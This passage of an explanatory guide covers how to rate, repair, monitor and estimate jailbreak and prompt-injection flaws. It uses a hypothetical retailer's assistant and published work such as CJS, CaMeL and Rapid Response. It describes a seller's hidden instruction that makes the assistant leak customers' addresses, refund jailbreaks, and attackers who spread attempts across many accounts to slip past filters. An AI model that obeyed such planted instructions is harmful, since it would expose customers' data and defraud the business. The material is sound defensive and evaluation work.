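If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the grader stops and rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise, graders may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They might raise it because one output is severe in itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

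Anthropic's Log4Shell example illustrates the zero rule. A jailbreak that leads a model to the vulnerability today gets CJS-0. The same jailbreak would have earned a higher rating in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the vulnerability. The rating is lower now because other available tools have improved, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

By Anthropic's account of the June dispute, Amazon's finding would presumably also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. That may well be right, but Anthropic wrote the rule within days of getting back a product it had lost for nineteen days over that finding. The floor would not prevent a low initial score, because it only stops graders from lowering a score later.

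The zero rule makes sense because, if attackers can get the same help from a free model, blocking it in Fable 5 inconveniences defenders and stops few attackers. But under this rule, a rating can also fall because a competitor releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. Every developer could then cite the others' models to justify lower ratings, and attackers would have more help than before. Ratings should therefore be dated and rechecked when the alternatives change.

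Because discoverability counts toward severity, publishing a jailbreak raises its score. This reflects the danger accurately, but it also lets a company make a finding look less severe by getting the finder to sign an NDA.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum wants developers to have a common method for measuring how severe a jailbreak is. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

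The four axes closely match Anthropic's, and each is scored from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up a severity score, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood score. Adding the two gives a final rating from low to critical, though capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. A jailbreak scores three for scope if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without specific redesign. Tom's Hardware calls the new draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

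The Forum stresses that a problem that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the company should handle it through its ordinary policies and security ratings. If the retailer used either scale to rank its own flaws, it would conclude that it had nothing to repair, because both scales measure help with cyberattacks and its entire list would score zero. A late refund on a lamp doesn't improve anyone's hacking skills, and a seller can collect home addresses without exploit code.

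### CVSS and OWASP's scoring system

Both schemes borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0 in 2023. NIST gave Log4Shell the maximum score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). This is consistent with the CJS-0 rating above because CVSS rates the flaw in the software, which is as dangerous on an unpatched server now as it was in 2021. CJS rates what a jailbroken model adds for an attacker who could simply look the flaw up.

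CVSS suits the retailer's conventional bugs, such as a refund tool that doesn't check who owns an order. Even there, graders can disagree, as Microsoft and the US vulnerability database did over EchoLeak.

Companies have also tended to repair vulnerabilities in order of score, but the basic score ignores whether attackers are using the vulnerability and what the affected system does. CVSS has optional adjustments for both, but people often leave them out. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with SSVC, a decision tree that considers more of the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability within 30 days. Choosing repairs by EPSS can reportedly reduce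 risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with one-eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of which ones attackers use, and companies mostly keep those records private.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, though its first versions concentrate on agents. It produces a CVSS-style numerical score and borrows SSVC's decision trees. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS. Of the systems here, it comes closest to meeting the retailer's needs because it can rate an assistant that issues refunds as well as a model that only answers questions.

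| System | What it rates | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Software vulnerabilities | 0 to 10 | Version 4.0 (2023) |
| AIVSS | Vulnerabilities in AI systems, starting with agents | Numerical | Version 0.8 (July 2026) |
| CJS | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Early draft (July 2026) |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Low to critical | Version 1.0, open for comment (November 2026) |

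Two scoring systems can also treat similar evidence in opposite ways. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that rises with the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which 0DIN uses to sort hundreds of submissions a month to its bug bounty. On the CJS scale, if ten models give the same help without a jailbreak, the score drops to zero. A note that "ten other models can do this" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes whether those models had to be jailbroken.

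None of these general scores can account for everything about a particular business. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that controls a company's live systems, even with the same technique. It expects most organisations to skip adjusting their scores for this, as most did with CVSS. The retailer's table of monthly losses is rough, but it includes that adjustment.

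### Developers who grade themselves

Developers that grade jailbreaks by private criteria can also disagree with one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that one company may give its top rating to a finding that another considers minor. They support the CJS project and want other developers to join it and extend it beyond cyberattacks. They say a good published scale should let an expert in the subject work out a submission's rating without asking the company.

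Publishing a scale doesn't settle who should apply it. Resilient Cyber compares the current arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, which some do, and argues that a body such as OWASP should do the work instead. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's scheme, so he isn't neutral, but the comparison is valid regardless of his involvement. Techzine is also uneasy about Anthropic trying to write rules for the whole industry.

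Developers have information that outsiders lack. In the Forum's framework, a jailbreak gets the highest mark for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Few people outside the company can run the model without safeguards to make that comparison. Outsiders can check the bottom of the scale more easily because it depends on what other public models can do. An independent grader could have repeated Anthropic's eight-model comparison in June if Amazon or Anthropic had shared the report.

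Officials would benefit from that independence too. Under pressure to act within days, they may overrate a finding because they will be blamed if they guess wrong, which is the same reason a developer underrates it.

### Giving each flaw an owner

Each ranked flaw needs a named person responsible for it and a deadline. At the retailer, the developer of the refund tool takes the missing date check, and whoever writes the system prompt takes the problem of the insults. Staff who manage the marketplace can suspend the seller behind the hidden instruction the same day, while a developer works out why the assistant followed it.

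If the underlying model is weaker in Portuguese, only its supplier can retrain it. Someone at the retailer should still be responsible for the flaw, so that it isn't listed as the supplier's problem and then ignored. That person should press the supplier for a fix and decide what the assistant may do in Portuguese in the meantime.

The rank should determine how quickly the owner has to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using against power grids, Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also promises to notify the government about significant jailbreaks. The retailer might allow a day for leaked addresses, a week for refunds and a month for insults.

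It may also decide not to fix the insults. If so, the list should record who decided, why, and when somebody will review the decision, because a new model or tool could change the answer. Somebody also has to reply to the student in Lisbon.

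## Repairing flaws and monitoring live use

The developer of the refund tool has a week to stop the late refunds. During triage, a date check on the test copy stopped 31 of the findings, so the check is one possible repair. There are at least four others, and some suit the retailer's other flaws better.

### Five repairs for one wrongful refund

The times below are rough guesses for a company like this one.

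| Repair | What it would stop | Time to ship | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Some late refunds | Hours | Possibly shorter or more hesitant answers |
| Retrained filter | Messages that resemble known attacks | Days to weeks | Honest messages blocked |
| Retrained model | Much of a class of attacks, unreliably | Months, if the supplier agrees | Unpredictable changes to other answers |
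| Reduced permissions | Every automatic refund after thirty days | Hours to days | Honest late claims wait for a person |
| Redesign | Many attacks, including some nobody has reported | Weeks to months | Some requests the assistant can no longer handle |

The system prompt already tells the assistant that refunds end after thirty days, but the student in Lisbon still got a refund. Firmer wording is quick to try and might bring the success rate down from 40%, but the model would still receive the rule as one piece of text among many. In Lakera's password game, longer protective instructions also made the answers to harmless questions shorter.

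A filter would struggle here because "My lamp is broken and I'd like a refund" is the same message on day 20 and day 60. A filter trained on the 31 findings might just learn to block Portuguese. It is more likely to catch the seller's hidden instruction that leaks addresses, because honest sellers rarely put commands to a computer in a delivery note.

The supplier could train the model to follow refund rules more faithfully. The retailer can ask for this but can't control when it happens, and the new model's behavior may also change in unwanted ways.

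Reducing permissions works best for this flaw. If the refund tool's own code compares the purchase date with today's date, the tool rejects late refunds in every language, whatever the customer said to the model. It also rejects honest late claims, such as one from a customer whose toaster fails in the second month. If staff handle 60 late claims a month at ten minutes each, the work takes ten hours and costs $300 at $30 an hour, compared with the $1,600 a month that the retailer expects to lose from the flaw. The date check does not stop false claims about recent purchases, such as a kettle bought last week.

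A redesign could go further by having customers choose the order and the reason from a form, so that the model never requests a refund. That would also stop refund attacks nobody has found yet, but customers could no longer ask for one in their own words.

The retailer can respond to the leaked addresses by suspending the seller today and retraining the filter next week, while its developers spend two months separating order notes from customer records.

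### What "over 99%" leaves out

After Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic retrained a classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how often the classifier blocks other techniques that produce the same behaviour.

It also counts attempts rather than attackers, so someone who keeps trying could still succeed occasionally. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may lack the detail a cyberattacker needs.

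The figure also doesn't account for false alarms, so a filter that blocked every coding request would score 100%. Anthropic acknowledged more false alarms in routine coding but didn't say how many.

Finally, the figure doesn't measure what an attacker can still get. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, which could produce the same results in Anthropic's own tests. The repair may therefore have done more to settle the dispute with the government than to hinder attackers.

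Anthropic soon changed its rules again. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the version released in September 2026 is allowed to find software vulnerabilities but still not to write exploits for them. About two months after the repair, the company was deliberately allowing most of what Amazon's technique had obtained. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the cyber safeguards should intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop comes from the new rule, so it doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling attacks from honest work.

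A filter can also need repair because it blocks too much. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic then checked that the new version still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic didn't publish a matching figure for missed attacks, so readers can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or only more permissive.

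### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single jailbreak. It argued that because no defence had withstood every attack, companies should put more effort into spotting new jailbreaks and quickly blocking similar ones.

Their method starts with one successful attack. A language model summarises the attack's strategy and writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. Engineers mix these with harmless messages and retrain the filter on the mixture. The researchers tried six jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open models, all behind the same filter.

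They then tested the filter on new attacks that used the same strategies, on attacks that used altered versions of those strategies, and on ordinary questions people had sent to ChatGPT. With one example per strategy, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the altered versions. The filter refused only slightly more harmless questions. Using all the imitations, instead of only repeating the original example, lowered the success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%.

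The study also compared four other quick repairs. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks. These patterns worked well on the observed strategies but lost more of their effect when the attacks changed. Another repair added a protective passage to each prompt, much like the retailer's changed instructions. It sometimes did better on altered attacks, but extra imitations barely improved it.

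The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might evade it. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which the judges described earlier often fail to do.

Anthropic later tried the general idea in a harder case, when it retrained a filter for Fable 5 within weeks to block one reported technique. It hasn't said that it used this method. The repair was fast, as the study's results would suggest, but it led to more refusals of legitimate requests than in the study. One likely reason is that a request to debug a program can look very much like a request to find its vulnerabilities, whereas most ordinary chat looks nothing like a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues also suspect that their low refusal rate came partly from training the filter on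 the same collection of harmless messages they used to test it.

They expect quick repair to work better when each failure does little harm. The retailer can tolerate a few late refunds while it retrains a filter, but an assistant that could cause a disaster with one reply needs a defence that works the first time.

### Designs that limit the damage

All of these filter repairs try to recognise an attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, instead ask how to build an agent that stays safe when the model itself can be fooled. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow this rule. At the retailer, the patterns might work like this:

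| Pattern | Use at the retailer | What an attacker could still do | What customers might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model only chooses from a list, such as "show my last order" | Trigger a permitted action | Requests missing from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads any notes | Change the text of a planned message | Tasks in which a note determines the next step |
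| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each note and answers yes or no | Falsify the answer for one note | Answers that need more detail |
| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools and another reads the notes | Falsify a value taken from a note | Tasks that are hard to divide |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program, which then handles the notes | Falsify a value in the program | Speed, and tasks that are hard to plan |
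| Context minimisation | The application removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Affect which information the application looks up | Replies that depend on the customer's exact words |

One of the paper's ten case studies is a support chatbot for a furniture retailer. This case is easier than ours because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the chatbot looks things up only in internal documents. They mainly worry about what customers type or are tricked into pasting. They recommend fixed limits that keep the model from accessing other customers' data, and they consider a list of approved requests, which would wrongly block any honest request the developers hadn't thought of. The paper argues for accepting these losses of usefulness but doesn't measure them in the case study.

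CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed in 2025, uses two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model turns the user's request into a Python program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't influence that order. An injection in a courier's note can change a value, such as the delivery date, but can't add a refund to the program.

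A false value can still do damage, for example if the program uses it as the recipient of an email. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Suppose a buyer's home address is labelled as readable only by the buyer and the courier. If a seller's note changes the recipient of a message containing that address, ordinary code can check the label and block the message without having to recognise the attack.

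Researchers disagree about how much this reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest on AgentDojo's office tasks and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *AutoDojo* (2026) used the same tasks and found a much larger loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks with no defence but only 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL also cut attack success to 0.3%.

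*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports independent reruns that may help explain the disagreement. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, some injections got through. Comparisons of CaMeL should therefore use usefulness and security results from the same setting. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. The programs CaMeL writes are typically longer than ordinary tool requests.

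Two of the attacks that worked with the checks off exploited an unusual task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. Keeping data from acting as instructions is hard when the user has asked the agent to follow it. The retailer would have the same problem if a customer uploaded a letter and wrote, "Please do what this says."

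The retailer probably doesn't need all of CaMeL. Its assistant has two main tools, so a fixed list of actions and a date check would provide much of the protection with less effort.

### Testing the repair

Before releasing a repair, the retailer should run four sets of tests on the test copy:

1. The original attacks, with the conditions that made them work.
2. Variants that the person making the repair has never seen.
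3. Harmless requests that resemble the attack.
4. Saved attacks on other flaws, in case the repair has reopened one.

As in triage, unreliable attacks need more reruns. Twenty failures in a row would be convincing evidence of a fix for the late refunds, which used to work 40% of the time, but the address leak worked only 2% of the time and would need 149 failures in a row.

A filter can pass the first set by memorising it, so someone other than the developer should keep the variants. Dividing the findings at random isn't enough, because if an attacker model wrote 300 rewordings of one request, near-copies would end up in both the training and test sets. The retailer could instead train the filter on Portuguese and English chat messages and test it on Polish emails. The date check ignores wording, so the testers should vary the dates and routes, for instance with an order that arrived in two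 parcels a month apart.

The harmless requests should include a valid claim on day 29, a customer who quotes the refund policy while asking about a delivery, and an honest order note in Portuguese. The retailer needs many of them to notice a small rise in false alarms. If a repair raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1%, it will block about 5,000 more honest requests a day. A test with 200 messages would on average show only two false alarms instead of one, while replaying 20,000 old messages would show about 200 instead of 100.

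The retailer should repeat all of this whenever the model or a tool changes. If it later adds a tool that gives customers store credit as an apology, the date check will still apply only to the refund tool, so a customer making the same late claim might now get $40 in credit. Anthropic retested its cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 even though Fable 5's had already been tested extensively. It ran its own tests, used two outside organisations and automated attacks by Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

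### What to record

Testers will miss some flaws, so the retailer also has to monitor real conversations. For each request, it should keep the full input and model version, which triage needs, as well as the account, the time, every tool request and its result, and the versions of the system prompt and filter. Without these records, staff who discover a flaw in October may be unable to tell whether September's update introduced it.

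The filter's score is worth keeping even when a message passes, because a run of messages from one account that all score just below the blocking threshold may mean someone is testing what the filter will allow. The conversation records should also link to the payment log, because an undeserved refund may look normal in the chat.

### Patterns across requests

Suppose the filter blocks 99% of attempts to use a known attack, and the retailer suspends an account after its tenth blocked message. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting one through before the suspension. With 20 accounts, the chance rises to about 87%. The retailer can prevent most of that increase if it notices that the accounts belong to the same attacker, perhaps because they share a payment card or send nearly identical messages.

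Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a similar reason for monitoring, noting that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only when software can examine many requests together. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that an automated attack could get past two companies' deployed filters, and recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of relying only on checks of individual interactions.

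The address leak would be hard to notice in a single conversation, since the assistant has good reasons to mention addresses. But if an employee groups the month's 20 leaks by seller, they all involve the same shop. Other patterns may be innocent. Twelve new accounts that claim refunds for deliveries to one address could belong to a fraudster or to students in one hall of residence, so an employee should investigate before suspending them.

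Requests from a stolen account can also look legitimate individually. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse in recent months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved login credentials stolen from business customers. When a thief uses a valid password, a change in the account's behavior may be the only sign. The announcement supports the need for monitoring, but it gives no counts or individual cases, so it doesn't show how much misuse monitoring catches.

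### How quickly to respond

The address leak costs the retailer an expected $10,000 a month, or about $333 a day. If an employee checks for such patterns once a week, a new leak will run for an average of three and a half days before the next check and cost about $1,170. With a daily check, it will run for an average of half a day and cost about $167. Both costs will be higher if the first check misses the leak, as it may well do when there have been only one or two victims.

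Whoever is on duty needs permission to stop the leak immediately by suspending a seller or switching off a tool, without waiting for a manager or a finished repair. Anthropic announced its retrained filter eighteen days after the government's order, and nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime. The retailer can't close its support desk for that long, but it could send all refunds to staff while the assistant keeps answering questions about deliveries.

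The retailer should record when each attack began, when somebody noticed it, when staff contained it and when the repair went live. A single "response time" would hide where the delay occurred. If most of the time passes before anyone notices the attack, hiring another developer won't help much.

### Thirty days of conversations

Monitoring across requests requires the company to keep them for a while, which reduces customers' privacy. Before Fable 5, some businesses had zero-data-retention agreements with Anthropic, under which it didn't keep their prompts and replies. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. Forrester notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and also applied to customers who used the models through other companies' cloud services. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic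 already kept their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained data, but a small group of approved reviewers may look at a conversation in cases such as when an automated system flags it for potential harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the material or the law requires the company to keep it.

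These controls didn't solve the problem for many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses. Some have to tell all their customers when another company starts storing their data. Rules may also restrict who can read legal advice or drug-safety reports. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of activity for serious misuse. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

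This arrangement makes sense when a thief is using a customer's account, because the customer wants to know and can act. It is less reassuring when the person misusing the model is also in charge of reading the warnings. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how its systems would link the parts of an attack spread across several companies that store their data separately.

The new safeguards were due in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* list shows that the 30-day retention default also applies to Fable 5.2, which was added on 9 November. Until the new safeguards are ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's immediate filters still cover that traffic, but the company has given up some of its ability to review it later.

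The retailer faces a similar choice about its own logs. Thirty days may be too short, because someone who misses a fraudulent refund in one month's accounts may notice the pattern only in the next. The retailer could delete the full conversations after 30 days but keep the account number, refund amount, filter score and software versions for a year. Staff could still find the twelve refunds to one address, but they could no longer read what the customers had written.

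## Estimating how many flaws remain

The retailer's developers have repaired the worst flaws, and the supplier has delivered a new model. Before releasing the updated assistant, the managers ask how many flaws are left. Nobody can count them, but test results support several narrower estimates, each of which depends on an assumption about how the testers searched.

### No success in 3,000 attempts

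Suppose a program makes 3,000 attempts to get a customer's address out of the new version, and every one fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. The highest plausible rate, p, is the one at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to

p = 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, it puts the success rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

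A success rate of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 successes in a million attempts. The retailer expects only about 1,000 attempts a month, so it would have about one leak and lose about $500 a month, compared with $10,000 before the repair.

The rule is a good approximation above about 30 attempts. With fewer attempts, the exact formula shows that a clean result can be weak evidence of a low success rate. The original test plan allowed at most 14 attempts per combination, and 14 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 19%. Two failures in a row are consistent with a rate of up to 78%.

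The 0.1% limit also assumes that the check catches every successful attempt. If it misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's automated checks did, the limit rises to about 0.13%. A lack of variety raises the limit much more. If the 3,000 attempts are 300 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the retailer has only ten independent results and the limit is 26%.

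Most importantly, the limit applies only if attackers' attempts resemble the tests. For example, a limit calculated from Nasr and colleagues' static test of GPT-5 Mini would have been badly wrong for their adaptive search, even though it would have been correct for the static attack.

### Flaws that appear only once

Suppose a few hundred of the retailer's staff now use the new version as if they were customers. In 5,000 conversations they report 60 findings, which triage traces to 25 flaws. Twelve of the flaws appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next finding will reveal a new flaw as

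flaws seen once / findings = 12 / 60 = 20%.

This is because 12 of the 60 findings involve a flaw that appears in none of the other 59, so each of those 12 would have revealed a new flaw if it had come last. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Turing.

The 20% is a share of findings, not of conversations or flaws. The chance that the next conversation reveals a new flaw is 12/5,000, or 0.24%. In both figures, a leaked address counts the same as an insult.

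Sixty findings are also too few for a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the method's error that holds however common or rare the individual flaws are. At 95% confidence, the bound is 67 percentage points with 60 findings, and reducing it to five points would take about 10,300. The actual error is usually smaller, but the 20% is still a rough guide.

An attacker model can make the estimate look much better. If the retailer uses one to add 300 rewordings of a known refund attack, the estimate falls to 12/360, or about 3%. That may be accurate for the program's next finding, which will probably be another rewording, but a different attacker might find something new on the first try.

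Deleting duplicate reports causes the opposite problem. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) warn in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that the method needs a record of every encounter with a defect. If triage keeps only one entry for each of the 25 flaws, every flaw appears once and the estimate becomes 25/25, or 100%.

The estimate has been described as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In one simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of the samples.

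Good–Turing has a longer record in ordinary software testing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any exposes a fault. He compared this to ecologists estimating how many species they have yet to see. He ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates he evaluated were reasonably accurate. They improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose inputs based on earlier results, which broke the assumption of random sampling. This is encouraging for attacker models, which adapt in a similar way. But Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's results can't be used to predict what users will encounter, only what the fuzzer will find.

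### Deciding when to stop

If testers recalculate an estimate every evening and stop the first time it falls below their target, they may stop because that day's estimate was low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that remains valid however often the testers check.

The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. An imaginary gambler wins 10% of the stake if none appears and loses 90% if one does. When the gambler's money has grown twentyfold, the testers can stop and state with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. New kinds of failure are common early on and could wipe out most of the gambler's money, so the method divides the money among bets that start at different times.

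Li and colleagues tried this on records of real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. At first, a session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. Using cheap, imperfect labels for most sessions reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

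With this method, a failure can be counted as new if existing repairs would not have prevented it, which fits the retailer's practice of grouping findings by cause. However, the experiment covered ordinary failures, not attacks. Tests can differ from real use only if the testers know how the two differ, and the retailer doesn't know how its tests differ from what future attackers will do. The method also doesn't account for severity. Li and colleagues note that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

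### What two teams find in common

To estimate the number of flaws, the retailer can compare two independent searches. Suppose its own team finds 20 flaws and an outside firm finds 15, with 6 in common. The firm found 6 of the team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The two teams found 29 different flaws between them, and about 21 remain. That estimate comes from capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

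The estimate is very sensitive to triage. If reviewers decide that one of the six shared flaws is two different flaws, the overlap falls to five, the estimated total rises to 60, and the number still unfound rises from 21 to 30.

The calculation also assumes that flaws found by one team are no easier than the rest for the other team to find. Teams with similar habits break this assumption. Suppose both teams write only English chat messages, which can reveal 50 flaws, and they get the results above. If another 70 flaws appear only in Polish emails, the true total is 120, but the estimate is still 50 because neither team could have found those 70.

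Dividing the work between the teams causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one team tests mostly refunds and the other mostly leaks, they might find only one flaw in common, and the same calculation would give a total of 300. The retailer should therefore give both teams the same scope but choose people with different backgrounds, and keep their results separate until both have finished.

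Software engineers have applied capture–recapture to the findings of independent inspectors of the same program, and later to users' reports. Published tests of it on LLM red teams are hard to find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object to counting defects at all, because ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. This objection is good for accidental failures but weaker for attacks, because an attacker may deliberately look for defects in obscure places.

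### Forecasts from failed attempts

The methods so far count each attempt as a success or a failure, but an attack that fails once might work on one run in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures that testing has not yet produced.

They estimate, for each test query, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by running the query many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. They then convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the most dangerous queries, the fraction scoring above ψ approximately follows

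ln(fraction) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the score of the most dangerous query in 100,000, they set the fraction to 1/100,000 and solve for ψ.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If it halves each time (an invented rate), the forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the most dangerous query | Chance that it works on one run |
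|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A team that ran 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. But a set of 100,000 would include a query that causes a failure about one in every seven times it is run.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A tenfold error is still large, since it could turn one success in seven into one in 70.

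Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model could phrase the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would work in more than half of its runs.

The method assumes that queries after release will be like the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The line depends on only ten points, so an unusual test set can shift it considerably. The researchers also never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in queries. That would take the retailer from 1,000 test queries to a day's traffic of a million requests, but not to a year's.

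Running 1,000 queries 100 times each would cost the retailer about $1,000 at one cent a run, but 100 runs per query are too few to measure a 1 in 3,000 chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by steering the model towards the harmful behaviour and then correcting the estimate for the steering. The retailer probably can't do this because it rents its model, but its supplier could.

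### Effort to the first success

An attacker may need only one flaw, so the retailer also wants to know how long it takes to find one. Davies (2025) used this measure in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team had found jailbreaks for every model it had tested, so reporting only whether it succeeded would have made all the models look equally weak.

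The time needed to find a jailbreak was about ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Within a single model, jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A company that published only the five-hour figure would make its product as a whole seem harder to jailbreak than it is.

Davies calls the measure rough. His team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time somebody spent inventing that attack. The team's methods have also become more sophisticated, which further complicates the comparison between the two models. He attributes the improved safeguards mainly to companies' targeted investment, not to smarter models.

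A single search is also weak evidence about the average time needed to find a flaw. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a search that succeeded after seven hours is consistent with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. If 40 hours of searching find nothing, the rule of three gives a lower bound of only about 13 hours for the average.

Computing effort is easier to standardise than hours of searching, which depend on the searchers' skill. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it has succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. They borrow the idea from conventional security, where the effort needed to break a system is called its "work factor".

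In one comparison, an attacker model rewrote its attempts against two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Within ten steps, it succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest version and 97% against the largest one tested. But succeeding on half of the requests took 15.5 trillion operations on the smallest version and 38.9 trillion on the largest, partly because a larger model does more arithmetic for every reply. When someone attacks the retailer's chat window, the retailer pays for that arithmetic rather than the attacker.

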